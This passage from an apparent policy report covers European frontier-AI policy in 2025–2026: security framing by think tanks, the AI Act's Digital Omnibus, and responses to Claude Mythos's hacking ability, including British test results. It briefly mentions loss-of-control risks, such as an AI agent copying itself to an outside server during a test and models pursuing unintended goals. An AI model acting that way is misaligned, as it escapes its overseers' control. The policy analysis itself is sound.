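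KIRA made other requests before and after this one. Its full entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), describes earlier lobbying for the AI Act to place binding transparency and evaluation duties on developers of general-purpose models. KIRA had urged the German government to approve the December 2023 compromise, which contained these duties. In September 2025 it submitted a study on expanding Germany's AI computing capacity, which proposed faster permits and better protection of data centres against hackers. The register lists parliament, the Chancellery and five ministries as recipients, but again not the interior or defence ministries.

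KIRA had supported binding duties, testing capacity and more domestic computing power at different times. These positions are compatible, since the duties were already law by 2025. But the March paper argued that Germany needed an institute and did not ask officials to defend Article 55 if someone tried to weaken it.

KIRA was making this case well before the alarm over Claude Mythos in spring 2026. Its December 2025 register entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) already used the same wording about threats to national security. Germany's National Security Council announced an institute only in June 2026, as the commentator Grimm noted the next day in *Getting frontier access*. The delay suggests that the argument alone was not enough, though it may have given officials a design to use once they wanted an institute.

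### Appeals to the European Commission

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies, wrote mainly to the EU institutions. Two of its submissions were for the Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports, yearly studies of long-term trends that feed into EU planning. The two submissions use the security case in different ways.

*CFG's response to the European Commission's call for evidence*, submitted by the Centre for Future Generations in March 2025, was about resilience. It opened with the power of American technology companies and the Trump administration's attacks on EU digital law. The Centre argued that a weakened democracy would be less able to prepare for biological threats or develop trustworthy AI. It called for strong enforcement of existing technology law and for public investment alongside regulation. It also promoted a "CERN for AI", a large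 public research institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva.

A year later, the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the EU's Strategic Foresight Report 2026* put more weight on bargaining. It proposed using access to the single market to secure access to frontier models before a crisis. A company that wanted European customers might, for instance, have to promise not to cut off European hospitals and power companies during a trade dispute. Such a promise would oblige the developer to keep supplying its model, but not to make it safer. The Centre also wanted stricter export rules for dual-use technologies, and investment in protective technologies, such as surveillance for new pathogens, ahead of those that create risks.

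The Centre for Future Generations also presented its investment proposals as security measures. Its *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* belongs to a series called "Strategic innovation for European security", which recommends ten technologies for EU investment, three of them in advanced AI. AI safety groups have long asked for research on making models reliable, and the series presents this research as a way to protect Europe, in a list that also covers defence and biosecurity.

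### The call for an AGI preparedness plan

In December 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* with academic co-authors. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. After reviewing about 300 sources, they concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe was not ready for it. They warned against treating AGI as "a mere regulatory challenge".

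Their executive summary, which the Centre for Future Generations also published, lists several dangers. AGI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, pursue goals at odds with human values, or concentrate power in a few hands. States and companies might race to develop it and use export controls or cyberattacks to hold each other back. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 per cent in the United States, and its models were six to twelve months behind. National governments held many of the relevant powers over defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, but had no clear way to act together.

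Negele and colleagues followed this diagnosis with a surprisingly modest recommendation for another report. They wanted the Commission president to appoint a figure of high political standing to write an AGI Preparedness Report within months, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, and present it to the European Council. The appointee would work out which AI capabilities Europe could buy from partners and which it had to control itself. This left the choice among the four kinds of support largely open, though the questions suggest access to models and money for European ones. Their caution is defensible, because they thought premature investment could be as damaging as losing access.

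Their intended audience was heads of government, who can instruct every ministry. The Commission president hardly needed persuading that AGI might be close. As Negele and colleagues noted, Ursula von der Leyen had said in 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan also anticipated a leap towards AGI. Accepting that premise had led the Commission towards more investment in European AI, which it could have pursued without becoming more concerned about misuse.

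### Twenty options and their political prospects

In early 2026 the Centre turned this work into a list of policies. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, in *AI Preparedness*, started with more than 40 proposals and tested them against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Seven staff members scored each proposal from one to three for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. The 20 they kept fall under three headings: build, defend and lead. Those closest to the debate over frontier models received these scores:

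| Option | Urgency | Political tractability | Difficulty | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure | 3 | 3 | 2 | Access to models; money for European ones |
| Research on AI safety | 3 | 3 | 1 | Mainly public capacity |
| AI experts in government | 3 | 2 | 3 | Public testing capacity |
| Research to harden models against misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 | Mainly public capacity |
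| A CERN for AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | Money for European models; public capacity |
| Promoting the Code of Practice abroad | 2 | 3 | 1 | Existing duties |

None of these would place a new duty on developers in the EU. The option on cyber defence ranked as both very urgent and easy to win support for. The Centre for Future Generations supported it by citing Anthropic's discovery in September 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude in a large espionage campaign. The Centre wanted Europe to control the whole development of the defensive model for the most sensitive uses. For less sensitive uses, it said a government could adapt an allied or open model, or buy a commercial one.

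The scores are the judgement of seven people at one think tank, and the Centre describes them as indicative. They show what a sympathetic group in Brussels believed governments would accept. The selection also favoured politically feasible proposals. The Centre may have left out new duties because they looked like a poor use of its effort while governments were discussing how to lighten the AI Act, so their absence does not show that it opposed them.

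### Proposals for red lines and compulsory reporting

Other papers did use security to argue for binding rules. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance organisation, reported on expert discussions about serious AI incidents. Participants worked on red lines (thresholds of unacceptable risk) and on the institutions governments would need to prevent and respond to incidents. Enforced red lines imply duties, and monitoring provides evidence about where to draw them. The organisation now describes its subject as AI governance and "security, sovereignty, and geopolitics". In March 2026 it also urged its readers in Canada's government to include AI agents in emergency planning.

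The most detailed scheme was not written for the EU. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) drew on incident rules in other security-critical sectors and proposed three phases:

- Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a reasoned argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
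- The developer promptly reports incidents to a government agency, which contains them.
- The agency uses what it has learned to strengthen the country's defences.

Suppose a developer claims its model cannot help a beginner break into a water company's control system, but two months after release an outside researcher shows that it can. This would probably not be a serious incident under the AI Act, because no water supply has failed. Under the proposed scheme, the developer would have to report it because the claim no longer holds. A security argument can therefore support a reporting duty that is stricter in this respect than the one already in EU law.

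### The premises they shared

Although the papers differ in tone and audience, most of them rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Frontier models are becoming powerful enough to change what attackers, armies and economies can do.
2. Governments cannot count on companies or allies to tell them about this in time.
3. European governments lack the expertise, computing power and domestic companies to cope on their own.
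4. Protecting the population from threats on this scale is a basic task of the state.
5. European governments should therefore treat frontier AI as a security matter and prepare for it now.

The first premise does not depend on AGI, since better hacking tools would be enough. For a cybersecurity agency, the espionage campaign of 2025 was stronger evidence than any forecast for 2035. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, supported the second premise, observing that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. On the third, the Centre for Future Generations found that Britain had recruited leading specialists within months, while the AI Office had to settle mostly for junior staff. But 27 national institutes competing for the same few specialists could make recruitment even harder for the Office.

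The conclusion is vague about what to prepare, so it supports an institute, a defence contract or a stockpile of chips equally well. The case for binding duties also requires the premise that developers will take too few precautions unless the law compels them. The incident scheme depends on that premise. Fox and Leicht did not need it, so a ministry could accept their whole paper and still vote for a weaker AI Act.

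### Secrecy and governments' own access

Critics of security framing worry that it will produce institutes that tell the public little of what they learn. KIRA's design gives them some grounds for this, because a body that advises the government, depends on companies' trust and reads classified files has several reasons not to publish an embarrassing test result.

Getting access to frontier models may even become the new institutes' main purpose. Grimm argued in June 2026 that Europe's security agencies and armed forces needed American frontier models, and that the institutes should secure that access. An institute with that job would be evaluating a company's model while asking the same company for early access to the next one.

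Fox and Leicht's answer is to divide the work. The AI Office and the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator due to enforce the AI Act, would make companies comply, while the institute would concentrate on understanding the models. This works if the institute's findings reach the regulators, but Fox and Leicht proposed no procedure for that. The incident scheme better answers the claim that security framing leads away from rules, because a government agency would receive legally required reports. It does less to address secrecy, since the reports would go to the agency and not to the public.

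### Accidents and loss of control

Another worry is that a focus on hostile people will draw attention away from dangers that involve no attacker. KIRA's phrase for the institute's research, "AI-supported threats", suggests a person using a model as a tool. It describes a criminal gang well but is a rather poor description of an AI agent that copies itself to an outside server during a test.

Loss of control nevertheless still appears in much of this literature. Negele and colleagues listed misaligned AI alongside terrorism, and the Centre for Future Generations gave its highest scores for urgency and tractability to safety research that includes methods for controlling AI systems. The Code of Practice also requires developers to assess loss of control. Researchers at RAND and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each published work in 2025 on preparing for loss-of-control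 incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites both.

Emergency planning probably suits these dangers better than national security does, because planners already deal with unintended events such as floods and industrial accidents. It can also begin before any damage occurs. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that frontier developers' safety policies, which combine tests before release with precautions planned in advance, align closely with the preventive phases of China's emergency-response framework.

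The objection is stronger against ministries than against the papers. An interior ministry that takes up frontier AI because of ransomware has little reason to fund research on whether models pursue unintended goals. If an autonomous agent shut down part of a power grid by mistake, officials trained to expect sabotage might also spend the first hours of the crisis looking for a foreign government to blame. Chatham House recommended that officials plan in advance how to explain an AI crisis, so that they can win support for a response without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

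The security case covers harms to rights less well than accidents. Fox and Leicht deliberately excluded AI's general social effects from their institute because they thought a narrow focus would keep it effective. That is reasonable for one institute, but it would not answer those who complained of a similar gap in the Code of Practice.

### Security as a reason to race

Many of these papers describe Europe as falling behind in AI. Fox and Leicht wrote that Germany was not yet even in the stadium for the race among the leading AI nations. Negele and colleagues measured Europe's lag in models, computing power and investment. A reader could easily conclude that Europe should build frontier models as fast as possible and drop any rule that gets in the way.

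Some of the Centre for Future Generations' proposals would help that reader. It wanted special zones where companies could build data centres quickly, simpler digital regulation, and research that would harden models against misuse "without resorting to restrictive governance". It also suggested that, as models use more computation, the EU consider raising the threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. It named no new figure, but a threshold of 10^26, for example, would remove that presumption for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote both the AGI report and the 20 options, later welcomed a Commission plan to speed up permits for data centres but feared it was "too little, too late", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

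The Centre replies that it does not want Europe to compete for the most powerful model. It considers Europe unlikely to outspend American and Chinese developers, and its submission for 2026 presents the EU as an alternative to technological races. Its proposed CERN for AI would work on trustworthy systems, and its verification plans would help rival powers check each other's compliance with an agreement to slow down. More computing power can serve these aims too, since safety researchers, like product teams, need it. A higher threshold could also be justified if it lets the AI Office spend its limited time on the most dangerous models.

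The Centre for Future Generations warned against choosing only some of the 20 options, because it thought they would work only together. But responsibility for them is spread across many ministries and the Commission, each with its own budget. An economy ministry could approve the data centres, cite Europe's security as the reason, and leave safety research to another ministry that has no money for it.

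## What digital and economy ministries wanted from the AI Act, 2025 to May 2026

While think tanks presented frontier AI as a security matter, the ministries in charge of the AI Act asked for more time to implement it. They complained mostly about the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover finished products and services. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing loans and running critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

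Companies usually show they meet such rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. In 2025 these standards were late, and the Annex III rules were due to apply in August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk did not depend on the standards because they could use the Code of Practice instead.

### Requests for delay during 2025

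Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2025, raised the idea of a delay with ministers. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Poland wanted to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act and other digital laws wherever technical standards were missing. It was particularly concerned about high-risk uses and smaller companies.

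Telecommunications ministers discussed the proposal on 6 June. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, suggested a two-year delay for some parts of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because of the missing standards. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to prepare, but she did not rule one out. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also wanted a pause. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act* quotes his warning that applying the Act as planned could leave Europe behind technologically.

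Some of these requests could have covered frontier models. The duties on their developers were due to start on 2 August 2025, and the Code was still unfinished in June. Poland's deputy digital minister told MLex that any delay should depend on completing the tools for compliance, including the Code. In July, 50 business leaders explicitly asked for a two-year postponement of both the high-risk rules and the model rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The Commission published the Code that month and the model duties took effect on time, so missing tools were no longer an argument for delaying those duties.

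Later requests focused on high-risk systems. CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* describes a Polish proposal to suspend fines for six to twelve months while authorities kept their other powers. France's minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a postponement at a Berlin summit in November. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," she said, according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

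Germany sent Brussels the most detailed request, a paper of more than ten pages, in October. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that the government wanted to delay the high-risk rules by a year, abolish the separate assessment of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and extend relief for very small companies to all small and medium-sized ones. It also wanted new criteria for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, so that the decision would depend less on training compute.

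### The December 2025 Council meeting

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and telecommunications ministers first responded collectively on 5 December. According to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025), they welcomed the proposal as a way to cut administrative costs and make the law more consistent, especially for start-ups. They also said that simplification should not lead to deregulation and that the EU should keep essential protections for privacy and fundamental rights. In formal conclusions adopted the same day, they described digitalisation, data and AI as key drivers of competitiveness.

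Over lunch, ministers discussed how cyberattacks affect daily life and how to build resilience against them. Torsten Schack Pedersen, Denmark's minister for resilience and preparedness, took part, so a preparedness minister had already joined the digital ministers to discuss cyberattacks. But the Council's summary of the debate does not mention AI models. In December 2025 these ministers were worried about both cyberattacks and the burden of AI regulation, but publicly treated them as separate subjects. Anyone claiming that the security argument later persuaded them would need evidence that they had begun to connect the two.

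### From the Commission's proposal to the May agreement

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other guidance. Once it decided that these were ready, companies would have six months to comply for Annex III uses, such as recruitment software, and twelve for Annex I products. Even if the standards were never finished, the rules would apply by December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products.

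Denmark, which held the presidency in late 2025, gave priority to this part of the proposal. In its *Presidency discussion note for the AGS on 15 December* (Council of the EU, 2025), it asked governments four questions, all about the timing of the high-risk rules. Governments disliked leaving the start date to a later Commission decision. They complained that the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability, and even some supporters of a pause had concerns, according to *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Cyprus took over the presidency in January 2026 and proposed fixed dates instead.

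In February, 21 governments commented on the Cypriot draft. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) opens with general remarks from seven of them. None of these remarks directly discussed the duties on model developers, although Germany referred to its October paper. Denmark said a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported in principle Spain's proposal to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the law until just before the original August deadline.

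A government could want lighter rules on some points and not others, so calling a ministry "for" or "against" the AI Act would hide real differences. Poland, for example, had argued for stopping the clock but opposed giving companies extra time to label AI-generated content, because it put users' right to information first.

Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached agreement on 7 May 2026. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the deal as part of the Commission's effort to make Europe more competitive. Governments gave the deal final approval on 29 June.

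### What changed in the AI Act

The final text, which the EU published on 24 July, delayed or eased many rules for AI systems but did not amend Articles 51 to 55, the rules on models with systemic risk.

| Part of the AI Act | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Delayed |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | Rules apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned | Delayed |
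| AI in machinery | Most requirements move to the EU's machinery law | Moved |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support its development but need not guarantee a particular level | Lighter |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Ban on AI systems that generate them, subject to conditions, from 2 December 2026 | Stricter |
| Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) | None | Unchanged |
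| Codes of practice (Article 56) | The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate but no longer approves it through an implementing act | Simpler procedure |
| AI Office (Articles 64 and 75 to 75d) | Promise of adequate resources; more detailed powers over AI systems | Stronger |

Germany did not get the new criteria for systemic risk that it had requested in October. The assessment of effects on fundamental rights remains, although companies can now reuse material from their data-protection assessments. The change to codes of practice matters little for frontier models, because developers can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. The Commission will still be able to fine model developers from August 2026.

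The promise of resources for the AI Office is weak. The preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the article gives no number and leaves the decision to the normal EU budget procedure. It does not guarantee the 100 safety specialists that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

### The AI Office's new powers

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, an American developer might sell a recruitment assistant in Europe that is built on its own frontier model. Once the high-risk rules apply, if the AI Office suspects that the assistant breaks them, it can demand information, enter the company's premises in the EU, question staff and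 order access to the system. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if the company does not cooperate.

These powers apply to systems, so they do not directly help the AI Office if it fears that the underlying model could help someone break into a power grid. It must use Article 55 and its existing powers over models for that. Inspecting the assistant might still produce useful evidence about the model, since the AI Office may use the information it collects for the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models. But it could not use these powers to collect information for an interior ministry's unrelated intelligence investigation.

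Governments also limited the AI Office's new role in several security-sensitive areas. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Cypriot presidency proposed early in 2026 that the Office should not supervise high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and the final law contains that exception. National authorities also remain responsible for certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions. Germany's digital ministry confirmed in April that Berlin had sought effective exemptions for security authorities (Bundesregierung (2026)). Governments therefore treated security as a reason to keep some systems under national supervision.

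Estonia accepted that the AI Office needed enforcement powers but objected to letting the Commission define them later through implementing acts. It considered inspections and penalties too important to leave out of the law itself. The final text sets out both in detail, which gives the AI Office a firmer legal basis than the Commission's original plan would have.

### Did competitiveness turn ministries against frontier-model rules?

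Digital and economy ministries were hard to interest in frontier-model rules, and one common explanation is that concern about competitiveness had turned them against regulation. Ministers from several governments said publicly that they disliked the high-risk rules, or at least their timetable, and the central purpose of the omnibus was to delay those rules. Ministers also justified the result on competitiveness grounds. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* records that when the Council adopted the omnibus, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called it a decisive step towards a more competitive EU.

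There is much less evidence of hostility to the duties on models. The clearest example is Germany's October paper, in which Germany asked for criteria beyond compute. These could remove large but unremarkable models from the systemic-risk group or add small but dangerous ones. The paper does not show which Germany wanted, but since it was about simplification, Germany probably hoped for a shorter list. Denmark's proposed moratorium would have ruled out new duties for frontier models but left existing duties in place.

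A more likely explanation is that most ministries had little reason to think about the Act's duties for AI models. The high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state, while the model duties affect only a few companies, and the leading ones are American. In its April statement, the German government stressed the needs of German industrial companies that build AI applications for their own sectors. It complained about overlapping regulation and wanted simple statistical methods excluded from the Act, but requested nothing on frontier models.

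The focus on competitiveness may still have held back frontier-model rules, because officials who spent months negotiating deadlines for product rules had less time to consider stronger duties on developers. The survival of Articles 51 to 55 also does not prove that ministries supported them. A government that wanted to change the systemic-risk threshold did not need the omnibus, because it could ask the Commission to use a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

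This gave advocates of the security argument a better starting point than outright opposition would have. A digital minister could support delaying the rules for recruitment software and want strict testing of models that might help attackers, without contradicting herself. But she lacked a reason to give model testing the same priority as complaints from domestic industry.

### The hacking alarm and the May agreement

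The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had been alarming European governments for about a month when negotiators reached their deal, but the law shows no visible response. Its only amendment specifically about cybersecurity deals with overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act automatically meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This rule already existed, and it is about protecting AI systems from attack, not preventing people from using models to attack others.

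Timing explains part of the omission. The Commission had designed the omnibus to delay high-risk rules, and governments needed to pass it before August. Governments and Parliament still added a new subject, the ban on sexual deepfakes. Belgium later said that this ban had been a condition of its support, in a statement included in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). But Spain had proposed the ban by February, so negotiators had far longer to consider it than to respond to Mythos.

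Ministers may also have thought no amendment was necessary, since Article 55 and the Code already dealt with cyber offence. They could take the danger seriously and still leave those duties unchanged. That reasoning does less to explain why neither Belgium nor the Commission mentioned AI-enabled hacking in their statements when the law was adopted.

Digital ministers discussed cybersecurity on 9 June under a separate package of laws. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026) reports broad support for strengthening ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and questions about how to identify high-risk technology suppliers.

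## Claude Mythos and European requests for access, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, while digital ministers were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not put it on general sale. The announcement gave finance ministers and cybersecurity officials their own reason to care about frontier models. Most of the European politicians who responded over the next three months wanted Europe to be able to use such models or build its own, and few asked for new duties on the companies that develop them.

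### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write and reason about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

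The model's ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender has to write a patch and install it on every affected computer. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers would have had the advantage for weeks or months.

Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through structured access. Eleven partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use the model to search their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It hoped to offer models of this kind to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

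The named partners were overwhelmingly American, and none was a European public body. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, and argued that the United States and its allies needed to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Europeans still benefited somewhat, because their hospitals and banks use the same browsers and operating systems as American ones. But a European bank could not use Mythos to search its in-house software, some of it decades old.

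### What the British tests measured

The best early outside evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on 13 April. The evaluation used two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

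Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

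The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which included industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

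Three successes in ten attempts is also a rough measurement. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent (a 95 per cent Wilson interval). An attacker can also try again, which makes the exact rate less important. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success and nobody noticed the failures, an attacker would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

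A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the rise from three to six on the first network. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress.

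Some observers thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. If the two models were comparable, European governments had less reason to seek access to Mythos in particular, but more reason to prepare for models of this kind, since Anthropic's caution alone could not stop attackers from getting such capabilities.

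### Finance ministers ask for access

The announcement quickly showed how little the EU could find out for itself. *Preparedness can't wait* (Świeboda, 2026), a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, noted that the AI Office had about 140 staff, 36 of them in its safety unit. The Commission confirmed that the Office had not received full early access to Mythos. In mid-April eight AI safety groups urged the Commission to strengthen its expertise, in effect asking for public testing capacity.

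Świeboda went further, proposing that developers should submit new frontier models to independent assessment against defined criteria before selling them, and that public bodies such as the AI Office should take part in restricted releases. The assessment would be mandatory if the EU wrote it into law. Świeboda advised against a licensing system in which a public authority approves each user, because it might shut out the civilian companies that run power grids and hospitals.

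Financial officials had already been discussing the danger at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. On 4 May, the euro countries' finance ministers discussed it in the Eurogroup, their informal body. The ministers wanted European companies to get access to the model, according to people Bloomberg interviewed for The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's abilities and risks, and that he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences with it.

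Banks had good reason to worry because they depend heavily on old software and on each other, so a failure at one can spread. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the largest American banks had already received access. They could therefore find and repair flaws in their software while European competitors waited, which made access a matter of competition as well as security. Finance ministers are responsible for financial stability, so they could discuss Mythos without claiming authority over AI policy.

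Spain's Carlos Cuerpo suggested that Europe might use the AI Act or other laws to help guarantee access, an unusual argument for regulation because the aim was to obtain a dangerous model. This probably would not have worked as the ministers hoped. From August the Commission would be able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the AI Office might then learn how dangerous Mythos was, but the Act would not oblige Anthropic to let a bank in Madrid use the model on its own software.

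Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Eurogroup's president, called for international rules on AI and said that frontier models might soon pose "challenges of a potentially systemic nature". He also thought Europe had to talk to Washington. But the ministers' practical request was for access, not for new duties on Anthropic.

### The European Parliament in May

Two days after the Eurogroup met, Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, citing short notice. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

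Committee members disagreed about what was missing. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the Austrian liberal Anna Stürgkh wanted "clear rules" against large attacks on hospitals and banks. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, wanted the Cyber Resilience Act to apply sooner. The Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis saw old software as the main weakness and asked the Commission to help companies get rid of it. Leïla Chaibi of The Left warned that developers, including Chinese ones, might publish comparable open models within six to twelve months.

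Officials replied that existing law was broadly adequate. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, pointed to the enforcement powers due to take effect on 2 August, including fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model's availability in the EU. Such a restriction would be little use against a company that was already refusing to supply the model, although the threat of a fine might matter to one that sold other models in Europe.

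Sioli also told the committee that the Office had analysed Mythos and found "significant capabilities". LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Office's talks with Anthropic had not produced access, so the Office must have relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed. Hans de Vries of ENISA was calmer than most of the politicians. He said companies were already repairing their software with weaker models, and he expected a few painful years followed by better security. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic precautions. Six of the 27 member states had still not put NIS2 into national law.

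A group of MEPs also wrote a letter about Europe's defences around this time. Kay Jebelli, a competition lawyer with clients in the technology industry, welcomed it as recognition that Europe lacked the right tools (Jebelli, in *MEPs and Finance Ministers Sound Alarm on Cybersecurity Defense*). Jebelli was using the letter to criticise EU regulation, so this description is weak evidence of whether the signatories wanted access, investment or something else.

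On 19 May the whole Parliament debated the subject at the request of Renew, the liberal group. Renew published four demands: stronger cyber resilience, a European strategy on AI and cybersecurity, faster implementation of NIS2, and a large language model that complies with EU law (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*). The table combines these demands with the speeches reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

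| Speakers | What they asked for | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | A strategy on AI-powered cyber threats; priority for European companies | Mainly money for European models |
| S&D (social democrats) | Investment in cybersecurity and cloud computing; "equivalent firepower" | Money for European models and computing |
| Renew (liberals) | A European language model; faster NIS2; an ENISA task force on AI | Money for European models; public capacity |
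| Greens/EFA | Access to Mythos as soon as possible; a European AI defence system | Access; money for European models |
| ECR (conservatives) | European models, cloud services and computing power | Money for European models |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | Protected infrastructure, security testing and exercises | Public capacity, though not for testing models |
| The Left | Supervision of models that can attack; investment in France's Mistral AI | Binding duties; money for European models |
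| ESN (far right) | Investment in European companies | Money for European companies |
| European Commission | Full use of existing laws; stronger European capabilities | Existing duties; money for European models |
| Council presidency (Cyprus) | Cooperation with industry; the AI Act's powers; technological autonomy | Existing duties; money for European models |

Money for European technology was by far the most popular request, and it came from groups that agree on little else. Even Brando Benifei, who led the 2025 protest against the Code of Practice's short list of compulsory risks, spoke about matching Mythos's power. He had not necessarily lost interest in regulation, since the obvious complaint in a debate about cybersecurity was that Europe had no comparable model.

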